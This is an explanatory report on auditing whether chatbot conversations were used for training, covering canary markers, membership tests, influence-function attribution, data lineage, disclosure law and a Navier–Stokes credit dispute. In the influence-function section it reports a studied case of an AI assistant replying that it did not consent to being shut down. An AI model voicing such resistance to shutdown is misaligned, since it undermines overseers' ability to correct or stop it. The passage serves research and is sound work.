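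Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with up to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 marked questions for three passes, and detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs at a significance threshold of 0.05. They used 20,000 replies per test, though 5,000 were enough for one model. When they added other text to dilute the marked questions to 0.7% of the tokens, only the two larger models still gave a significant result. In a fine-tuning set as large as OLMo 2's, 1,000 marked messages would be only about 0.1% of the prompts.

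In reinforcement learning, a company may use people's ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a marker for detecting this kind of training. An auditor uploads documents that contain a rare trigger, asks for replies with an odd feature, such as a fixed row of emojis, and rates those replies highly. If the company trains on the documents along with the ratings, the trigger should make that feature more likely in the new model's replies.

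With 1% of the training examples marked, the test detected 67% of the models trained on such documents, at a false positive rate of 10%. The 67% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 33% to 77%. The reward models learned the habit well, but only about a fifth of the effect reached the final model, and the effect disappeared when fewer than 0.1% of examples were marked. Planting random strings in the same experiment gave an AUC of 0.54, close to chance.

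Chen and colleagues estimate that 1% of a typical reinforcement learning dataset is hundreds of conversations to a little over a thousand, which a determined auditor could produce. Their test uses token probabilities, though repeated sampling could in principle replace them. It also sets its threshold using models trained without the documents, and an outsider doesn't have such models. Choosing the trigger and the feature at random from a long list would provide a comparison without them.

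Rating the chatbot's responses can make it hard to test whether a company respects an opt-out, because a positive result might only show that the company used the feedback as its terms allow.

### Random strings that were already there

Some conversations contain usable markers by accident. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency wallet addresses that people included for their own reasons. Because the tester knows how programs generate such strings, they can make 127 new ones for each original and rank all 128 together.

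With 100 identifiers per collection, the p-values were at most 0.0031 for every collection that the tested models had trained on, including the Ubuntu chat-room messages, and at least 0.066 for every collection they hadn't. The alternatives have to match exactly, and even a difference in capitalization produced false positives.

A programmer whose old chats contain 100 hashes from a private project could therefore run this test without having planted markers beforehand, if the model's token probabilities are available. Few other users have so many random strings in their chats. Rossi and colleagues also tried changing the numbers in school math problems, but the exact guarantee does not hold there because a person chose the original numbers. The same would be true of the doses and dates in a medical conversation.

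### How a marker could disappear from a chat log

The experiments above used books, web pages, benchmark questions and documents, so some of what follows is expectation.

Removing duplicates from training data threatens most markers because they depend on repetition. According to Meeus and colleagues, developers mostly compare whole documents, which would leave in place different conversations that contain the same marker. Deleting repeated passages would remove the marker. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using slightly different copies of each marker to avoid this.

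De-identification may be a bigger problem for markers made of random characters. OpenAI's Privacy Filter masks passwords and account numbers, and a 40-character random string resembles both, so the filter would probably mask every copy of the marker, although these studies didn't measure this. A marker made of randomly chosen ordinary words, as the Smart Compose canaries were, should be more likely to survive.

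Meeus and colleagues found that two common kinds of quality filter, fixed rules and perplexity limits, did not affect their traps, which resembled human writing more than random strings do. A company that picks only its best conversations for post-training might still reject one that contains a meaningless phrase.

Rewriting a conversation into synthetic exercises would probably remove a random string, since the string has no use in the exercise. Huang and colleagues don't expect their word pairs to survive arbitrary rewriting, though the pairs mostly survived random deletions and synonym substitutions. *The Canary’s Echo* found that synthetic text leaks information about the data used to fine-tune the model that wrote it. But canaries designed to test a model directly work less well when the tester has only the synthetic text.

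A marker in the user's message may also leave little trace in supervised fine-tuning, where developers commonly train only on the answer. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that the way a canary's secret appears in the input greatly affects how much the model memorizes. A user could ask the chatbot to end every reply with the marker phrase, which would put it in the text the model learns to write. If the company kept the prompt and had another model write a new reply, the phrase might appear there too. This method is inferred from how the training works, and it would fail if the company removed the instruction.

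A user who can't see token probabilities could show the chatbot the planted phrase among 19 alternatives, in random order, and ask which one it recognizes. Because the user picked the planted phrase at random, the chatbot's first answer has a 5% chance of being correct by luck. The test is valid but would probably often fail to detect training, since a similar multiple-choice quiz did no better than guessing in OLMO-DETECT.

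### Who can prepare, and for whom

The test runs after training, but the marker has to be in the conversation before the company collects it. A mathematician who shared a proof in March and becomes suspicious in December can't add a marker to the March conversation. Adding one to new chats could only show whether the company trains on those chats.

Someone who plants markers has to choose between sensitivity and detail. Putting the same marker in 200 conversations makes it easier to detect, but a positive result doesn't show which of those conversations the company used. A different marker in each conversation would show this, but each marker would then have too few copies to detect in most training sets.

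An employer has enough conversations to avoid part of this problem. If staff reach the chatbot through the company's own software, the software can add a marker to every conversation. With 500 employees who each have ten conversations a month, one marker would occur 60,000 times in a year. The employer could use a different marker for each department and check whether business chats stay out of training as promised. A privacy group could give one phrase to thousands of volunteers, although the chatbot company could delete the phrase if it noticed it.

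An auditor can plant one marker in accounts that allow training and another in accounts that have opted out. Finding the first but not the second would be evidence that the company respects the opt-out. If neither shows up, the markers may have been too weak, so the auditor can't draw a conclusion.

The developer is best placed to run these tests because it can insert canaries after all filtering, control the number of copies and compute the loss exactly. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces canaries that are much easier to detect in fine-tuned models than earlier ones. Google's *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares further designs, including strings of 60 random tokens.

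Developers can also use canaries to check a claim of differential privacy. If the cap on any one example's effect is ε, a canary ranks first among c strings with probability at most

e^ε ÷ (c − 1 + e^ε)

If training is differentially private with ε = 1, a canary should rank first among 32 candidate strings at most about 8% of the time. If 40 of 200 canaries (20%) ranked first, the developer would know that its training did not provide the protection it claimed.

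Canaries are a less reliable guide to how much the model remembers of real conversations. Strange strings are easier to memorize than ordinary sentences, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* found that inserting more canaries can greatly increase memorization. A developer that plants thousands of them may therefore overestimate how much its model remembers of any one user's chat.

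## Tracing a model's output to training data

A company can train a model on a conversation without noticeably changing any of the model's answers. If a mathematician pastes a proof strategy into a chatbot and a newer model later proposes the same strategy, data attribution can be used to investigate whether the conversation caused it. Data attribution estimates a training example's influence on a particular output, meaning how much that output would change if the model had been trained without the example. The output has to be measured as a number, such as the model's loss on a particular reply or the share of attempts in which it proposes the strategy.

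### Retraining without the conversation

The most direct test of whether a conversation affected a model's output is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the two models. Testing each conversation this way takes a full training run. This is practical for a law firm that fine-tunes a small model, but the developer of a frontier model is unlikely to do it for one chat.

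A single retrained model may not settle the question either, because two training runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose the loss on the suspicious reply varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and leaving out the conversation raises the loss by 0.001 on average. Making the average difference twice its standard error would take about 3,200 runs with the conversation and 3,200 without it.

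Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid this noise by holding every random choice fixed. The second run starts from the same weights and uses the data in the same order, but multiplies the conversation's loss by zero, so any difference between the two models comes from leaving the conversation out. The result applies to this particular model, which is what matters to someone with a complaint about a released chatbot. However, many standard training procedures are so sensitive that a tiny change in the weight of one example can change the output erratically. A small difference between the two runs might therefore have little to do with the conversation's content. To address this, Ilyas and Engstrom adjust the training procedure so that small changes in the data have small, regular effects.

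### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining a model without retraining it. They come from 1970s statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) derive them for language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest total loss over all examples. At that point, the total loss has a slope of zero in every direction. Now add a little extra weight ε to one example, m. The lowest point moves by a small step Δ, and the slope at the new point must again be zero:

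H × Δ + ε × ∇L(m) ≈ 0

Here ∇L(m) is the gradient of the example's loss, which has one slope for each of the model's weights. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian. Its entries show how quickly each slope of the total loss changes as each weight moves. Setting ε to −1 removes the example, so

Δ ≈ H⁻¹ × ∇L(m)

Multiplying this step by the gradient of the output f gives the change in the output:

change in f ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(m)

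Each factor has a plain meaning:

- ∇L(m) is how hard the example was pulling on each weight at the end of training. An example that the model already predicts perfectly doesn't pull at all.
- H⁻¹ is how far the weights give way when that pull disappears. If many other examples hold a weight in place, it hardly moves.
- ∇f is how much the output depends on the weights that moved.

A toy model that estimates repair times in hours has one weight for replacing a screen and one for replacing a hinge, and it adds them if a repair involves both. The training data has eight screen repairs, which took 3 hours on average, and two hinge repairs, which took 5 hours and 1 hour. Training with half the squared error as the loss sets both weights to 3, so the model predicts 6 hours for a repair of both parts.

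Each example adds 1 to the curvature of its weight, so the curvature is 8 for the screen weight and 2 for the hinge weight. Suppose one of the screen repairs also took 5 hours. The gradient for either 5-hour repair is 3 − 5 = −2, and leaving one of them out changes the 6-hour prediction as follows:

| Example left out | Estimated prediction | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 5-hour screen repair | 6 − 2/8 = 5.75 | 5.71 |
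| 5-hour hinge repair | 6 − 2/2 = 5 | 4 |

The two examples have gradients of the same size, but the hinge repair has much more influence because only one other example helps determine the hinge weight. The same applies to a conversation about an obscure subject. The estimate for the hinge repair is only half of the real change, because the formula assumes a small step and this example is one of only two involving hinges. The hinge example has no influence on the prediction for a screen-only repair, which doesn't depend on the hinge weight.

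If both hinge repairs had taken 5 hours, the model would fit them exactly, so the gradient and the influence of each would be zero. Retraining without one of them would not change the model's estimates. But if both were removed, the model would have no basis for estimating a hinge repair. The content of a conversation can therefore matter even when the conversation's influence is low, because another text may have supplied the same content.

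High influence isn't evidence of membership either, because the formula can score a conversation that was never in the training data. It then estimates the effect of adding that conversation.

### From a toy model to 52 billion weights

For a model with 52 billion weights, the curvature matrix has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which works in four steps:

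1. Replace the curvature matrix with a simpler version, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so the original matrix may have no usable inverse.
2. Treat the layers of the model as unrelated, so the matrix splits into one block per layer.
3. Within a layer, treat the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs. The block then becomes a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, and the small matrices have about a million each.
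4. Keep the directions given by the small matrices, but measure the curvature along each direction from data.

Most of the remaining computation goes into calculating a gradient for every candidate training text. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work by scoring dozens of outputs at once and by preselecting texts that shared words with the output. They still searched only a fraction of the pre-training data. They also used only some of the weights in each layer and studied models before post-training.

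One traced output was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a governing coalition that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, though it shared few words with the reply. So a conversation could affect a large model's output through its ideas alone, and a search for matching words would miss it.

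Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was usually spread over many training texts, and that a text's influence fell to almost zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the output. A conversation that gives a proof strategy before the problem might therefore get a very low influence score for an output that gives the problem first.

Influence function estimates describe the effect of a small adjustment that stays close to the finished model, which can differ from the effect of full retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC, a method for computing these estimates, against that kind of adjustment and left open how well it matches retraining.

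### Random projections

A slower approach estimates each training example's influence by retraining the model many times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes training models on random subsets of the data, recording each model's output, and fitting a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were present. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. These regressions, called datamodels, predict the results of retraining well, but accurate ones can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023).

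TRAK needs only a handful of trained models. It approximates the model's output as a linear function of its weights, which turns the problem into logistic regression, where a good formula already exists for estimating the effect of leaving out an example. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. Gradients that point in similar directions usually still do after this projection. TRAK then averages the scores over the trained models to reduce noise. Park and colleagues report that on an image task and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

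In a theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK's straight-line assumption causes substantial errors but still lets it separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. This separation can fail if the projected lists are too short.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers usually check these methods by removing random parts of the training data, often 1% or 5% at a time, and retraining the model on what is left. For each part, they add up the influence scores of the removed examples to predict the change in an output. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 when the predicted order is perfect and about 0 when the predictions are random guesses.

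Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and averaged the results over 50 outputs:

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few copies saved during training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
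| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC, the method from Ilyas and Engstrom, goes backwards through the training run and calculates how each update would have changed if an example had counted slightly more or less, so it doesn't have to assume that training reached the lowest possible loss. Ilyas and Engstrom's test data most like chat logs was a collection of instructions and answers that included volunteers' conversations with an assistant. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, on that collection, MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more of the data at once.

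Analyzing each output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. If the user already suspects a particular conversation, retraining once without it takes less. MAGIC is worth the extra compute when nobody knows where an output came from, because it scores every training example in one backward pass.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this computation by running each backward pass on a mixture of outputs. They used a 92-million-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories. Accurate results still needed roughly one pass per output. For 500 outputs, 500 passes gave a correlation of 0.995, but the best method reached only 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

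The less accurate methods may still find the few most important texts. A random 1% of the data mostly contains examples with almost no effect on the output, and a method can rank those badly and still rank the top texts correctly. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

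In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions give a high rank to the sentences that taught a model a fact. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that could teach a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and used the facts that a model got right only when those sentences were in its training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both names in the fact. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, about two-thirds mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

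These sentences may really have influenced the output, for instance by making "Buenos Aires" a more likely answer in general. But a text can influence an answer without being where the model learned the fact, so a high score for a mathematician's conversation wouldn't show that the model learned the strategy from it.

### Searching the training data for matching words

Text search takes far less computing power. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that compares a model's reply with all of the model's training data and shows the documents that contain the same stretches of text. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply of 450 tokens, even though the training data contains trillions of tokens.

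The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search can rule out half of the remaining positions, so finding a phrase among four trillion positions takes about 42 steps. The tool picks out the longest matching stretches of text and ranks the documents containing them with BM25, a search-engine formula that gives more weight to shared words that are rare.

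A match shows that the words are in the training data, but not that they caused the reply. The model might have written the same sentence without the matching document, especially if thousands of others contain it. The lack of a match is also only weak evidence that a conversation had no influence, as the scene with Hal shows.

Small edits are enough to break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming variables and functions. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a method designed for tracing code did. Each changed name split the text into shorter pieces that also appeared in many unrelated programs. Removing identifiers from a chat would have a similar effect. In "My sister Odile starts chemotherapy in Lyon on Monday", masking the name and the day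 leaves "starts chemotherapy in Lyon on" as the longest intact stretch, which many other people could have written.

### Conversations in other words

A developer that turns one conversation into fifty exercises spreads its content over fifty texts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning the same value, so that the model could have learned them only from the researchers' documents. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. For a fact stated in N documents, they checked how many of those documents were among the N top-ranked texts.

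TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% of the right documents when there were 50 per fact. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. After Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. In a harder task, where the model had to learn rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method found more than 32% of the right documents.

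BM25 did well throughout because the documents and the questions shared unusual words, such as the names of the invented functions. De-identifying a conversation may remove such words.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. Only a few words in a document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. The usual gradient also shrinks as the model gets better at predicting a token:

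usual gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. When p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so a token the model has learned thoroughly contributes almost nothing. The two identical hinge repairs had no influence for a similar reason.

They corrected this by using the log-odds gradient and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents added, the correction raised the share of the right documents that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%. To see whether the log-odds gradient also helped with real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents from another dataset and retrained the model. Removing the documents that TRAK originally ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8%, while removing those it ranked highest after the correction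 lowered it by 40%. Some of the earlier failures were therefore due to how the methods scored documents, and attribution methods may get better at finding reworded sources.

### Membership tests on reworded texts

Some membership tests also pick up reworded texts. Yin and colleagues, whose ADRA+ method trains a copy of the model to reconstruct suspected texts, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a random part of a set of olympiad math problems. They ran the tests on the original problems and again after another model had reworded them. The AUCs were:

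| Test | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| ADRA+ | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Comparison with a second model | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Plain loss | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Rewording the problems only slightly weakened the tests that score how well the model reconstructs a text, but it weakened those based on token probabilities more. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves traces of a problem's content as well as its exact words. Math problems are a favorable case for detection, however, because rewording has to preserve the numbers and the question. The experiment also trained the model on the original text and tested it on the reworded version, whereas a company would train on reworded text and the user would test the original.

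A test that tolerates rewording is less specific. Yin and colleagues see little harm in this when checking whether a model has trained on test questions, since a model can also learn the answer from a paraphrase. For a user checking whether their chat logs were used, it makes false positives from other people's similar conversations more likely.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. A user's conversation could affect the teacher, and the teacher's text could pass that effect on to a student that never trained on the conversation.

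Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on step-by-step solutions written by either DeepSeek-R1 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then tested whether they could recognize the solutions in its training data. ADRA had an AUC of 0.98 for DeepSeek and 0.85 for Gemini, compared with 0.55 and 0.70 for plain loss. But the non-members were the other teacher's solutions to the same questions. A student trained on DeepSeek's solutions learns to write like DeepSeek, so ADRA might mistake a DeepSeek solution outside the training data for a member. The result is good evidence that ADRA can identify which teacher a student learned from, but weaker evidence that it can recognize a particular solution.

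It also covers only the step from the teacher's text to the student. To link the student's output to a conversation, the tester would have to trace the output to some of the teacher's text, and then trace that text to the conversation. Errors in the two estimates would compound. *The Canary's Echo* found that synthetic text leaks information about the data behind it, which suggests that a trace of the conversation can survive in the teacher's text. To test the whole chain directly, a developer would have to retrain the teacher without the conversation, regenerate all the synthetic text and train a new student on it.

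### Rediscovery and shared sources

In a dispute over an idea, such as the one about Navier–Stokes, the model may have found the idea by itself or learned it from a published source. Retraining can separate these cases if the developer removes the possible sources one at a time and then together. Suppose a proof strategy appears in a user's conversation and in a published paper, and the developer asks each retrained model to solve the problem 1,000 times. The invented numbers below are how often the model proposes the strategy:

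| Removed from training | Only the conversation taught it | Only the paper taught it | Either was enough | Neither was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The conversation | 5 | 400 | 395 | 400 |
| The paper | 400 | 5 | 395 | 400 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 400 |

If the developer removes only the conversation, the result changes noticeably in just one of the four cases. When either source alone was enough for the model to learn the strategy, the influence of the conversation is close to zero. Removing both sources distinguishes that case from independent discovery.

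Removing the paper in practice means removing every text that contains its idea, including lecture notes, forum posts and other people's chats, which is difficult. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, a model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of 3,221 facts right. A model retrained without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and without many that mentioned only one, still got about 400 of those 660 right. It may have learned from sentences that the deletion rules missed or from related facts, or it may have guessed correctly, since the test was multiple choice. A proof strategy can be expressed in many more ways than the capital of Poland, so a developer could easily overlook a source and conclude that the model found the strategy independently.

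As with verbatim passages, a rough check is to try a model released before the conversation. If the older model proposes the same strategy, the newer one could have found it without the user's help. If it doesn't, the newer model may still have found the strategy itself because it is better at mathematics.

### Who can trace an output

All of these methods except that rough check need more than a chatbot account. OLMoTrace needs the full training data but not the weights, so a developer could run such a search for an auditor without handing over its model. EK-FAC and TRAK need the weights and the text of every example they rank.

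With an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, anyone can estimate how their own conversation would influence an output. But if the training data is secret, they can't compare that influence with the influence of other possible sources, or tell whether the conversation was in the data. SOURCE also requires copies of the model saved during training, and MAGIC requires control of the training run. Outsiders can therefore use MAGIC on these models only for fine-tuning that they do themselves. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens of text, much of it about biosecurity. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on biosecurity questions 21 times as much as retraining without a random 10%.

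A law firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on 5,000 conversations can use all of these methods on its own data. The developer of a frontier model also has the access it needs, but tracing an output to pre-training data with MAGIC would take several times as much compute as pre-training the model. EK-FAC would take less compute but be much less reliable. If the developer has already deleted the conversation, it can't compute the conversation's gradient or search for its words.

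## Developers' records and the Navier–Stokes dispute

A developer with good records can look up whether it trained on a conversation, without testing the model at all. Engineers use the term data lineage for the trail that connects each training example to its origin. For one conversation, it would take four records:

| Record | What it contains | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The user's plan, training setting and feedback on the day of the chat | Whether the conversation was eligible |
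| Export | Which conversations the company copied into which dataset, and when | Whether it entered a dataset |
| Training run | Dataset versions, number of passes, dates | Which model trained on it, and at what stage |
| Model | The earlier model it started from, and any models that wrote or graded its data | Whether the conversation could have arrived indirectly |

Suppose a user who allows training has a conversation on 10 March. On 2 April the company copies it into version 7 of a fine-tuning set, and in May it trains a model on version 7 for two passes. The records then show definitively that the conversation was used, at which stage, and for how many passes. If the company instead made its only export on 5 March, before the conversation took place, the export could not have included it, and nobody has to search for it.

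Data lineage records show whether a conversation was included in the training data, but not whether it changed any of the model's answers, which is a question for attribution methods.

### Where the trail breaks

De-identification removes the first link, between conversations and user accounts. OpenAI lists "Disconnecting From User Account" among its privacy measures for ChatGPT conversations. After that step, an engineer can't look up a person's conversations by account. The company could keep a private table matching conversations to accounts, but anyone with the table could undo the de-identification. De-identification therefore protects users' privacy from the company's staff, but it also makes it harder for users to find out what happened to their chats.

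A user who still has the text can partly get around this. The company can run its masking filter on the user's copy and search the training data for the result. If the filter masks 40 tokens spread evenly through a 2,000-token conversation, the stretches between them average about 48 tokens, which is long enough to search for. A lookup by hash would fail if even one character differed, because that would change the whole hash.

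Rewriting breaks the trail too, unless the company stores the source conversation's ID with each exercise it makes.

A chat's contribution to a model is hardest to trace when a company uses one model to train the next. Suppose model A trained on a billion conversations, and the company then has A write exercises for model B and grade B's answers. Each exercise comes from A, so even perfect records would show only that any of the billion conversations might have contributed to B. A company that trains on chats and reuses its models in this way can hardly ever rule out a contribution from a particular user.

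Dates can still rule out some routes. If the newest conversation in A's training data is from June, nothing typed in August can have reached B through A. To rule out every route for text typed in August, the company would have to check the date of the newest user data behind every model and dataset that fed into B, including any models that only graded answers.

### Proof of training data

Internal records convince only people who trust the company that keeps them. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a remedy they called proof-of-training-data, a procedure by which a developer can convince an outsider that certain data produced a certain set of weights. In outline:

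1. The developer saves copies of the model during training, together with the training code and a list of the data it used between one copy and the next.
2. It hands over hashes of this material, so that it can't change anything later without being caught. It also commits to the random seed that determines the order of the data.
3. The outsider checks that each copy has an unusually low loss on the data it is supposed to have just trained on. Models briefly overfit to recent data, so a false list should stand out.
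4. The outsider picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same.

In experiments, the checks caught many kinds of cheating. A developer that trains on a few chat conversations it left off the list would be harder to catch. Even when the list is accurate, repeating the training on different hardware produces slightly different weights, and the effect of a handful of extra conversations could be too small to distinguish from that variation. The outsider also needs access to the training data, which would include other people's chats.

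The procedure has another problem that better cryptography wouldn't solve. It verifies which examples the model trained on, and an exercise rewritten from someone's conversation is a genuine training example. Unless the developer also documents how it made the exercise, the outsider can approve the whole run without learning that the conversation was the source.

In a less ambitious audit, a user gives the text of a conversation to an auditor, who searches the datasets on the company's premises and reports only whether it was there. OpenAI has proposed something similar in a copyright case brought by news publishers. The publishers obtained a court order for about 20 million ChatGPT logs, according to Notebookcheck's *Court ruling against OpenAI*. OpenAI says the New York Times had rejected its offer of targeted searches of the sample, for example for chats that might contain text from the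 newspaper's articles. To investigate a user's complaint, an auditor would have to do the reverse and search the training data for text from a chat. The 20 million logs wouldn't be enough, because a chat log doesn't record what the company later did with the conversation.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

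The Commission's template for the summary has a section on user data, where the developer has to state whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, such as their prompts, and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes those products in general terms. Another section covers synthetic data and the models that generated it. A "no" under user data would be more informative than a "yes", which confirms what someone who never opted out could already have guessed from the company's terms. The duty to provide a summary begins only when a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a model that a company uses solely for its own research can go without one.

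California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, likewise requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes personal information, when the developer collected and first used it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The collection dates could in principle rule out a recent conversation, if the developer gave them separately for chat data. Neither law entitles a user to an answer about a particular conversation.

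European data protection law lets people ask a company whether it processes their personal data and request a copy. A company that can no longer tell whose data it holds may be excused, unless the person supplies information that identifies their data. Someone who kept the text of a conversation could try supplying that, but it's unclear how far a company would have to search its training sets.

A December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also limits when a developer can claim that its model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data directly from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant. Regulators judge each case separately and can ask how well the model resisted membership inference and extraction. Most failed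 extraction attempts are weak evidence about whether a text is in the model, so a developer needs more than a few unsuccessful prompts to support its claim.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge asked whether chat logs had been used to train a language model, which lineage records are supposed to show. Buckmaster is a professor at New York University and Alpöge works for Anthropic, though both describe their collaboration as private. They were studying whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. For the Navier–Stokes equations, this is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Euler equations are a version without viscosity, a fluid's internal friction.

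The pair were trying to produce a blowup using a smooth external force on the fluid. According to Willison, they worked for almost a year and heavily used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
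| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved, and sets its model to work on the open ones |
| 5 September | The model's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem, also with a smooth force |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI researchers |
| 8 September | Both sides publish |

On 6 September Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. His account, published two days later, is quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. He wrote that he was told the model "did not look up user data". When he asked again about training, he wrote, "I did not get an answer". Scientific American identifies the person he asked as Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used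 the pair's data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

### What OpenAI denied

OpenAI wrote in its announcement on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our ..." had "helped improve our models", though it thought this unlikely.

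The first of these statements is about access. A model can learn from a conversation in training without anyone looking it up afterwards, so the denial and the admission can both be true. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports a similar point from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access. If true, this rules out a lookup but has no bearing on what was in the training data.

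The next evening, 9 September, OpenAI went further in a statement to the New York Times, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. The company said "categorically" that Buckmaster's "Codex prompts over the last two months" could not have affected the system "in any way, including training".

This statement is narrower than a retraction of the earlier admission, because it covers only the two months before 9 September, from about 9 July. The Euler result of 15 August falls within that window, so if the statement is right, Buckmaster's prompts about the breakthrough did not contribute. Up to ten months of earlier work falls outside it. Buckmaster describes most of that year as slow progress through the literature and preliminary results, but the pair were also pursuing the strategy of extending earlier blowup results to smooth forces. They also obtained a result for flow through porous material before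 the August breakthrough, and Buckmaster has given no exact date for it. The statement mentions neither Alpöge's prompts nor any use of ChatGPT.

The two-month limit may be a clue to how OpenAI could be so sure. If Buckmaster had opted out of training for the whole year, the company could have said so without mentioning a period. If instead the newest user data behind the model dated from before July, OpenAI could rule out all later chats by comparing dates, without finding any of the prompts. That would also explain why it could be definite about August but said nothing about May. This is a guess, since the quoted statement gives no reason for the limit.

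The training start date of 28 August shows that OpenAI could have used the August sessions, but it doesn't prove that it did, because a developer can start training in late August on data it finished collecting in spring. In a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), Buckmaster took the date as an admission that OpenAI had used data from after his result. In a later statement, OpenAI denied using the August sessions.

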